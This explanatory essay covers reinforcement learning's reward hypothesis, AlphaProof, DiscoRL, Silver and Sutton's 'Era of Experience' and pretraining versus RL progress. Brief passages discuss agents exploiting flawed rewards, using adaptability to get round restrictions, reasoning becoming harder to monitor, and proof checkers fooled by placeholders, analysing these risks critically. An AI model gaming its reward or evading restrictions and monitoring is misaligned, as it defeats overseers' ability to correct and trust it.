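In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel and Anna Harutyunyan of Google DeepMind and the psychologist Mark Ho argue that their field should re-examine three assumptions, including the reward hypothesis. The other two are that researchers should mainly model environments, not agents, and that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. Abel, Harutyunyan and Ho want to abandon those two but only qualify the reward hypothesis. They still consider reinforcement learning a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents, and suggest also describing goals in other ways, such as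 constraints or logical statements.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, develop this by treating reward as a notation whose meaning is the ordering of policies it produces. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Other small changes to the notation can alter its meaning. If a runner training for a marathon adds a reward for each day's improvement but no penalty for getting slower, the best policy may be to slow down and improve repeatedly.

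Other notations also cannot express some goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov reward with temporal logic, which states goals in terms such as "always" and "eventually". Each can express an ordering of policies that the other cannot. Agents can calculate efficiently with Markov reward, which gives it a practical advantage.

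### What this means for someone giving instructions

A reward function ranks every possible outcome, but a person who asks a robot to clean the kitchen has not ranked them all. Somebody therefore has to decide how many clean dishes make up for a broken plate, or leave it to be determined by accident during training. Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient procedure for turning preferences into a reward, but someone has to specify the preferences first.

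Giving an agent memory fixes many of the failures, including those involving consistency and running totals, so the theorems are a smaller obstacle than they may appear. Absolute priorities, limits on averages and values that people can't compare remain difficult. These are common in instructions, which often include words like "never" and "no more than", or ask the system to check before making a difficult choice.

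Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify another difficult group, which they call modal tasks. These depend on what the agent could do, whereas a reward normally scores what it does. Examples include requiring that an agent always be able to return to where it started, or that a robot's work be reversible. They proved that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks of this kind.

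Developers can enforce some of these instructions outside the reward, for example by blocking certain actions or requiring a person's approval. They may need to do so even when a perfect reward exists, because they may not find it, and an agent can exploit the difference between the reward they wrote and the one they wanted. Silver and Sutton proposed in 2025 to let users adjust the reward. This would help people who discover what they want only when they see the results, but an adjusted reward that is still a single number has the same limits.

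## AlphaProof and DiscoRL: a proof checker as reward, and learning rules found by machine

Formal mathematics avoids most of the difficulties of expressing a goal as a number, because software can check whether a proof is correct. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to prove theorems with the help of such a checker. DiscoRL, another DeepMind project, used rewards to find the learning rule itself, which people had written by hand for DQN and MuZero. DeepMind published papers on both in *Nature* in 2025.

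### Proof as a game for one player

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. People usually build a proof with tactics, short commands that each carry out one step, such as splitting a claim into two parts. After each tactic, Lean displays the current assumptions and what still needs a proof.

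*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving theorems in Lean as an RL problem. The observation is what Lean displays, and the action is a tactic, written as text. To prove that some prime is larger than n, for example, the agent might begin by naming the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. It would then have to show that this factor is larger than n. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out.

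The reward is −1 for every tactic, with no bonus for success, so the agent earns most by finding the shortest proof. The checker instead affects learning by filtering the training data, so AlphaProof's network trains only on proofs that Lean has accepted.

When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the return counts only the longest part. Suppose one tactic leaves two parts that need 2 and 8 more steps, and another leaves two parts that need 5 each. The proofs are equally long in total, but their returns differ:

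uneven split: −1 − 8 = −9

even split: −1 − 5 = −6

Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage the agent to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof finds its tactics with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's. A network with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) guides the search by suggesting tactics and estimating how many steps remain. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, but a tactic can be almost any line of text, so the search is limited to a sample of suggestions and draws more at the points it visits often. If a goal has split into parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, since the whole proof fails if any part does. Unlike a Go player, who can't take back a stone, AlphaProof can return to any earlier point in the proof.

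### The problems AlphaProof trained on

AlphaZero could generate endless training games by playing itself from the same opening position. AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove, because no single starting point in mathematics leads to every problem, and people had written far too few statements in Lean. The researchers therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean.

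Experts began by translating about 2,500 problems by hand. The researchers expanded this set to about 70,000 examples, partly by letting Gemini attempt problems that already had an expert translation. A quick version of AlphaProof then tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent, and the researchers kept the attempts that passed. The finished translator produced many different Lean versions of each problem. In total, AlphaProof drew on the following material:

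| Material | Amount | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematical text for pretraining | 300 billion tokens | Mostly people |
| Proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's shared library | 300,000 | People |
| Problems in ordinary language | 1 million | People |
| Problems translated into Lean by hand | 3,500 | People |
| Problems translated into Lean by machine | 80 million | Gemini |
| Variants of each very hard problem | Hundreds of thousands | Gemini and simpler programs |

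The translator's first attempt was right on 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems. Mistakes did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

A scheduling program chose the statement for each attempt, favouring new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not others. This kept the difficulty about right, as a well-matched opponent does in self-play. After a success, the network learned to predict the tactics in the proof and the number of steps left at each point. Throughout this phase, 10% of its training examples still came from Mathlib and 90% from its own proofs and disproofs.

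The main RL phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the training problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

### Training on variants of a single problem

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, leaving out geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary concepts. AlphaProof proved 33% of them with two minutes of search per problem on one TPU, and 44% with 12 hours.

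When a long search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof went back to training. Gemini, guided by 791 examples, wrote variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and potentially useful intermediate results. Simpler programs made systematic changes to the problem's assumptions and goals. The most promising variants served as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. A copy of the network then trained on the variants and the original problem, using the same loop as before. It could learn from solving easier variants while it still couldn't solve the original.

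With 500 TPU-days per problem, this method raised the share of Olympiad problems solved to 58%. The extra 15 percentage points took a thousand times as much computing power as the 12-hour search. On 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, AlphaProof solved 28% with the two-minute search and 56% with the longest training. The next best prover in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 5%.

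At its best, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator also did worse in combinatorics, succeeding on 33% of problems compared with 81% in algebra, so poor training material may explain part of the gap. Combinatorics may also be harder to prove in Lean.

### The 2024 Olympiad

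The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, DeepMind's systems solved four of that year's problems and scored 28 points. AlphaProof earned 21 of these by solving two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combines a language model with a program for deducing geometric facts, earned the other seven. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The total was at the top of the silver-medal range, one point below the gold threshold of 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

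AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds once it had a formal version. AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on problem variants for each of the three problems it solved. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to work on all six problems.

Experts also helped the systems by translating the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though they were unable to translate one of the combinatorics problems during the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved.

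Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. Gemini generated 500 possible answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each answer. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% to the second, but only 7% to the hardest.

### What people supplied and what the checker added

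From AlphaGo to MuZero, DeepMind had removed one kind of human help after another. AlphaProof reversed this trend and, like the original AlphaGo, began by imitating people. It probably had to, because a network that started by writing random text would hardly ever produce a valid tactic, let alone a complete proof, and so would have almost no successes to learn from. DQN had the same trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, and there is no weak opponent in mathematics to make early success easy. People also supplied the problems, the library of known results, the examples for the translator and the design of the search.

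Training with the checker gave AlphaProof skill beyond those examples. Its success rate on problems it had not trained on kept rising during the RL phase from the level of the network that had only imitated Mathlib. The final version solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations each, which earlier versions could not match even with far more. It produced all the new proofs it learned from. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that reward can take a system well beyond its human training data, but it is no evidence that the system could have done without that data.

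### Gemini Deep Think's proofs in ordinary language

A year later, DeepMind reached a higher score without Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, earning 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions in parallel before it answers. Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded them by the same criteria as the students' work. OpenAI's model also scored 35 by solving the same five problems, as Willison notes in a blog post that shares Google's title.

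RL contributed to this result too. Luong and Lockhart say they trained the model with new RL techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving material. They also gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. They do not explain how they calculated the reward.

Without a formal checker, developers have to judge proofs in less reliable ways. Hubert and colleagues mention two common methods: comparing the final answer with a known solution, and having another system compare the reasoning with a reference proof. The first can reward a lucky guess, and the second relies on a system that makes mistakes. Both also require someone to have solved the problem already. Deep Think's success suggests that such imperfect rewards can still work well when added to a strong pretrained model, although expert graders had to confirm that its five proofs were correct.

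### The Cohen–Lenstra result

By December 2026, DeepMind's systems had moved from competition problems to research. Their best-known result concerns how numbers factor. A whole number is a product of primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Number systems that add the square root of a negative number are called imaginary quadratic fields. Each has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

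In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted a range of statistics for class groups. One prediction is that the number of elements whose fifth power is the group's equivalent of 1, averaged over all imaginary quadratic fields, is exactly 2. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for third powers in 1971. For fifth powers, mathematicians had not even shown that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

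DeepMind proved in a 191-page paper that the average is exactly 2. A second, 70-page paper proves, among other things, that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by three. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the initial discovery and the later advances to Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents and runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University, guided the work and also used an agent called Aletheia 2. Its predecessor searches the web as it works on research problems, according to a paper that Pagano co-wrote (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

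Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, which accepted them without extra axioms. Cogentic used Lean to confirm a result, whereas AlphaProof had relied on Lean for its training material. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a pretrained model can do in a team of agents than of what reward alone can produce.

It is hard to say how far the agents would have got without Pagano, but Cogentic does not always need a mathematician. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports on six papers that Google released a week earlier, for which the system started from the problem statements and had no mathematician's help. One paper gives the first method of factoring whole numbers that makes no random choices and provably takes less than exponential time.

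### How DiscoRL finds a learning rule

All the agents described so far learned by rules that people had designed, such as DQN's formula for correcting its estimates. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced such formulas with a neural network, the meta-network, which they trained using rewards. Two of the researchers, David Silver and Satinder Singh, had also co-written "Reward is enough".

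The method has one learning loop inside another. In the inner loop, a large population of agents practises, each in its own environment. Each agent produces a policy and some extra predictions that the researchers assign no meaning to. The meta-network, which all the agents share, takes in each agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. It starts out random, so its changes do not help at first.

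The outer loop improves the meta-network by estimating how well the agents perform after their updates and calculating which adjustments to the meta-network would have made them perform better. For instance, if agents do better when they react strongly to an unexpected reward, the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to make such reactions stronger. After this training, the researchers can freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in environments it was not trained on.

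Some of the extra predictions came to indicate when a large reward was approaching, or how varied the agent's choices were about to become, though nobody had specified these as useful things to predict.

### DiscoRL's results on Atari and unseen games

The first rule, Disco57, came from agents playing the 57 standard Atari games. New agents trained with it scored 13.86 on the same games, higher than agents using earlier human-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. It would be 1,386% on the percentage scale used for DQN, but it isn't directly comparable with MuZero's 2,041%, which was a median.

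An interquartile mean also hides the worst failures, and DeepMind objected to average scores for the same reason when it introduced Agent57. Although the new agents started from scratch, the rule they used had been developed on the same games.

Games not used to discover the rule are a better test of it. Oh and colleagues tried Disco57 on ProcGen, whose games have computer-generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets of tasks to the training environments to produce a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, and that the discovered rules improved with more, and more varied, training environments.

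A trained agent still plays only one game, but experience of some games has improved how agents learn others. DQN and AlphaZero lacked this kind of generality.

Discovering the Disco57 learning rule took about 600 million steps of experience per Atari game, or 34.2 billion in all, according to *GREMLIN* (2026). *GREMLIN* applied the same procedure to small, randomly generated games and used 225 million steps, less than a hundredth as many.

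The rules may also work less well in some settings than in others. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a human-designed method for teams of agents, on a navigation task. With partners that were already trained and fixed, the team's performance improved by an average of 0.04 under Disco103 and 1.00 under MAPPO, over eight runs each. This is only one task, and it suits MAPPO, but the result suggests that a rule discovered by agents practising separately may be poor at teaching agents to cooperate.

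DiscoRL partly answers the objection that an agent's success depends on a learning method chosen by people, as MuZero's did in the Ms. Pac-Man test. DiscoRL also uses reward to select the method, but people still designed the outer loop and the agents' networks, and chose the games.

### Why both depend on rewards that are cheap to check

AlphaProof and DiscoRL could learn as they did only because software supplied their feedback very quickly. If each of AlphaProof's 80 million training statements had led to a single proof, and a mathematician had needed 10 minutes to check it, the checking would have taken about 1,500 years without a break. Human judges would have been even less able to keep up with DiscoRL's 34 billion steps, but video games calculate their scores automatically.

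The feedback also has to be hard to fool, because a system that trains on millions of accepted attempts will learn from any that the checker accepts by mistake. Lean lets people mark an unfinished part of a proof with the word "sorry" and carry on. AlphaProof's designers had to reject tactics that used this placeholder, and they ran a separate final check that each proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

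Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement means the same as the original question. At the 2024 Olympiad, experts had to make sure of that. Machines have since become much better at working in formal language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its model Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in about 11 days in August 2026. As more mathematics becomes available in Lean, systems trained with a proof checker will have more to practise on.

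Other qualities of good mathematics have no checker. Lean accepts any correctly proved theorem, whether pointless or profound, so its output can't be used to train an agent to judge which problems are worth solving or which new concepts to define. Hubert and colleagues regard this as a central difficulty in moving from competitions to research, where mathematicians build theories as well as solve problems. They say that how to give AI a sense of mathematical taste or beauty is an open question.

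Most work outside mathematics and games is more like choosing a good problem than checking a proof. Software can test whether a program produces the right output, but not whether a legal argument is persuasive or a history book is fair. Developers can ask people to judge such work, which is slow, or train a model to imitate those judgements, which is faster but adds the model's errors to the people's. They can also wait for results, as a doctor does after prescribing a drug, but a patient may take months to recover, and the treatment can't be repeated 80 million times.

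## The 2025 case for agents that learn from their own experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton's chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, argues that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from real results, as a doctor does, even when those results take months to arrive. The chapter reports no experiments, but later events have partly tested its prediction about the limits of human data. Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea.

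### Simulation, human data and experience

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into eras. In the era of simulation, agents such as DQN and AlphaZero learned by RL inside games and simulators, and others mastered poker and StarCraft II. Each problem was closed and had one exactly defined reward. The two concede that these agents never progressed to open-ended problems, which have many possible rewards and no clearly right one.

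In the era of human data, a single language model could write poems, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, so most researchers turned away from agents that learn for themselves. Reinforcement learning survived in a reduced role. When developers train a model on human ratings, the ratings largely replace a value function, and the model's knowledge from text reduces its need to explore. AlphaZero had discovered strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, and Silver and Sutton think the field lost this capacity for discovery when it turned to systems that imitate people.

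"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes future agents that would combine the breadth of a language model with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery. It cites AlphaProof as an early case because the system started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated around 100 million of its own.

### The claim that human data sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton argue partly from a shortage of data. They say developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the mathematical, scientific and programming data that could still improve a strong model, and that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing". Synthetic data from a fixed procedure don't help for long, since a stronger model soon has nothing left to learn from them. Data from an agent's own experience improve as the agent does, much as an opponent in Go improves when a program plays against itself.

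The essay also argues that relying on human judgement limits how well an agent can perform. If experts rate a health assistant's advice before anyone follows it, they can reward only advice that already looks good to them. If professional Go players had rated AlphaGo's moves one by one during training, they would probably have taught it not to play move 37.

The last argument is that human data can't contain the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. This is true, but a model trained on human data might still discover some of them. A new proof may consist largely of methods that people have written down many times, and a model that has learned those methods can combine them in a new order. Silver and Sutton allow for this, saying only that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics. A fair test of the limits of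 imitation therefore has to separate what a model learned through reward from what it learned from text.

### Four changes to how agents learn

According to the essay, the new agents will differ from the language models of 2025 in how long they learn, how they act, what rewards them and how they think.

A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want each agent to have one continuous stream of experience, as an animal does, and to keep learning from it for years. A language tutor could then find out which exercises a pupil remembers six months later. It could also set a difficult lesson that the pupil dislikes at the time but that helps them become fluent later.

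The agents would also act on the world directly. Language models mostly read and write text, a channel made for people's convenience. An agent in the era of experience could use a computer's screen and keyboard as a person does, call other programs, point a telescope, or run experiments with a robotic arm.

These agents' rewards would be grounded, meaning that they would come from the consequences of an action, whereas today's rewards often come from someone's opinion of the action beforehand. People can supply grounded rewards too. A cook who reads a cake recipe and calls it promising is prejudging it, but someone who eats the cake and reports enjoying it is giving a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton list dozens of other signals, including exam results, resting heart rate, energy consumption, profit and likes. A reward can be grounded without being a good one. Social media likes are real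 events, but an agent that maximised them could do a great deal of harm.

The last change concerns reasoning. Models that reason in words have learned to do so largely from human examples, and Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. They also worry that such models inherit human mistakes. A system that had learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments, and an agent that never tests its beliefs against the world would repeat its teachers' assumptions. One possible remedy is a world model, which predicts the effects of the agent's actions. A health assistant could predict how a user's sleep would change after it recommended joining a gym, compare the prediction with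 what happened, and correct the model.

### Rewards that the user can correct

"Reward is enough" argued that one simple reward might produce broad intelligence. Silver and Sutton repeat the argument in their 2025 essay but acknowledge that an agent with a single fixed reward would make a poor general assistant, because people want to steer an assistant towards whatever they need. They therefore propose a reward function that itself learns.

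Their scheme has two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward calculated from measured signals, which a neural network chooses and combines to suit the user's goal. For "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results, and for "improve my fitness" a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps. At the upper level, users say how satisfied they are, and further training adjusts the network to correct any mismatch between the reward and their satisfaction. Because the signals arrive continuously and users need to comment only occasionally, a little human data can direct a lot of learning.

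An invented example, with two adjustable weights in place of the neural network, shows how this could work. A user asks for help with fitness, and the reward function scores each day from the readings on a watch:

score = 0.5 × steps/10,000 + 0.5 × hours of sleep/8

Two possible days then score as follows:

16,000 steps and 4 hours of sleep: 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05

10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.00

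The agent earns more when the user sleeps too little, so it learns to suggest walks late at night. After a week the user reports exhaustion. The watch had measured everything correctly, but the formula gave steps too much weight. Training on the complaint changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8:

16,000 steps and 4 hours of sleep: 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.72

10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.00

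Now the agent does better by protecting the user's sleep, although nobody wrote a rule about sleep or checked its plans in advance.

The scheme also depends on something connecting the exhaustion with lack of sleep, when too much walking or a cold could equally have caused it. The new weights still reward some bad days. Under the old formula, a day with 4 hours of sleep beat the balanced day once the user walked more than 15,000 steps, and the correction only raises that threshold to 30,000. Staying in bed for 12 hours and not walking at all now scores 1.2, which beats both of the days above. Further complaints could lead the network to cap how much each signal counts, but the user has to live through each mistake before correcting it, which may be acceptable for a few bad nights but not for a dangerous combination of drugs.

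In a footnote, Silver and Sutton note that one can treat the user's feedback as the agent's real reward and the measured signals as a means of raising it. On that reading, the agent still maximises a single number, which is how satisfied the user appears to be. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that the proposal leaves the main technical problem of alignment unsolved.

### Risks and claimed safety benefits

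Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, so they require more trust. Agents that stop thinking in human terms may also be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton also say that people could lose their jobs to automation.

AI systems can become harder to interpret even before agents abandon human data. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that part of the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model has become harder to monitor.

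The essay sets some possible benefits against these risks. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a fixed system may carry on as before. It could also recognise that its behaviour is causing distress, and stop. But a reward-maximising agent has a reason to stop only if distress lowers its reward, so this benefit depends on the reward function penalising distress correctly. The adaptability that lets an agent work around a broken part could also help it get round a restriction just as easily.

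The second benefit is that people can adjust the reward. If an agent were maximising paperclips, people could change its reward at the first signs of trouble, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when somebody games the system, and they admit that it offers no guarantee. Adjusting the reward should work best for harms that are slow, visible and reversible.

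They also expect the physical world to slow AI that improves itself, because no agent can complete a drug trial overnight. This is convincing for drugs but much less so for AI research, most of which takes place on computers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Such advances need computing power, but they don't depend on slow clinical trials.

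### Pretraining since the essay

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. These figures make it possible to check whether progress from pretraining was running out. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing the same for every token in the test text, the evaluator averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. The average is called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would score 0.92, and one that gave 50% would score 0.69.

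*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on test text from OpenAI's own code, and that a model scoring about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These small differences compound with each token, so over 100 tokens a fall of 0.15 makes the correct passage about three million times as probable.

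Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models with a colleague at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

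These figures contradict the idea that pretraining was approaching its limit, but the essay's description of the situation in 2025 holds up better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who saw so little change in 2025 could reasonably have suspected that good data was running short.

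A more ordinary explanation comes from the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), who suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The suggestion is tentative, but Anthropic's figures fit it. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because the loss had kept falling beforehand. If gw is right, data shortage did not cause the slowdown, and some of OpenAI's recent speed comes from catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI's test set was small.

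Other evidence suggests that the supply of useful data is less fixed than the essay assumed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published methods for building models from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from different years, then trained small models on the combinations. Improvements in the data reduced the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models. The newer collections came from broader searches of the web and better filtering, so developers were still finding ways to get more out of human text. But models this small need only a fraction of the available text, so the experiment can't show how close the largest models are to using it all.

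Falling loss also doesn't show where the training text came from. If newer models learn partly from text that older models wrote, some of the improvement may not come from human data.

### How much of the progress came from reward

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to 虎嗅网, the proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community confirmed it. Within weeks, Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra predictions. Systems first trained on human text can evidently help find knowledge that no human text contained. The ceiling claim is therefore false if it means that such systems cannot go beyond what people already know.

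Silver and Sutton's actual claim still holds, because it was about imitation alone. Developers train models like these with RL after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer describes RL as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, so researchers can compare models that had similar pretraining but different amounts of RL.

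Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. Their scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than either, but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Some of it comes from the extra computation o3 uses for each answer, although RL taught it to reason at length. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at nearly the same loss.

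The timing of progress at OpenAI and Anthropic also points to RL. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer traces the industry's acceleration in 2024 to OpenAI's models alone and observes that Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, as one would expect if they had started large-scale RL for reasoning at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to the coding agents that now help its researchers, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

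Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he writes that the field's methods are mostly ways of harnessing what a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it. On this view, o3 beat GPT-4o because RL had taught it to use abilities that both models already had. The scores are compatible with this explanation, but also with RL having taught o3 something new, because a test of prediction can't distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that has it and rarely uses it.

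The mathematical results suggest that both pretraining and RL were needed. OpenAI had been using RL for reasoning since 2024, but the groundbreaking mathematics came after its pretraining improved in 2026. Better pretraining alone also did not make GPT-4.5 as good as o3. A decisive experiment would be to give an open problem to a recent model never trained with RL, with the same computing power and human help.

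Much of the RL in this period was also a kind that Silver and Sutton favour. Raschka notes that most of the attention in 2025 and 2026 went to RL with verifiable rewards, in which software checks whether an answer is right. These rewards depend on the result rather than on an expert's prior judgement of the attempt. Human judgement may well limit what agents can achieve in work that only people can assess, and the 2026 proofs provide no evidence either way.

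The essay was wrong, or at least premature, in suggesting that training on human data would bring little further improvement. The most successful systems of 2026 learned first from human text and then from experience, and the first stage was still improving.

### Learning over months and years

Agents have become much better at long tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to 虎嗅网. But a few hours is short compared with the months or years that Silver and Sutton have in mind, and an agent can finish a long task without learning anything from it, so that it is no better at the same task the next time.

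Long streams of experience look like the least developed of the essay's four changes. In Raschka's outline of current systems, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software, or "harness", lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Both kinds of training normally end before a customer uses the model. Later use changes the model itself only if the developer trains a new version on the records.

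The harness can still carry information between conversations. Many assistants keep notes and consult them later. The essay's definition of RL is broad enough to include this, because under a footnote, an agent may adapt by any means, including through material in its context, without any change to its network. A tutor that noted which verbs a pupil gets wrong could adjust its lessons for a year. It would know more about the pupil but would not necessarily have become a better teacher, because notes preserve only what the system wrote down.

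AlphaProof changed its network while working on a problem, but it could do this only because Lean checked each attempt almost immediately. An agent that receives one fitness score a day gets 365 a year. A company could pool the records of a million users and have 365 million days of data within a year. An agent would learn from that data what usually helps people sleep, but much less about how one user will respond over ten years, because those consequences would still take ten years to observe.

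Continual training also risks catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network trained only on new material to lose older skills. A replay memory like DQN's reduces the problem, but storing and replaying a lifetime of experience would take a lot of memory and computation. Silver and Sutton cite work by Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) on agents that learn from each step as it arrives.

Even if the technical problems were solved, developers would have a reason for caution. They test a model before release and assume that customers will use that same model. An agent that kept learning for years could drift from the behaviour that passed those tests, so the developer would have to keep testing it for as long as it kept learning.

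## Reward hacking and the problem of steering a reward maximiser

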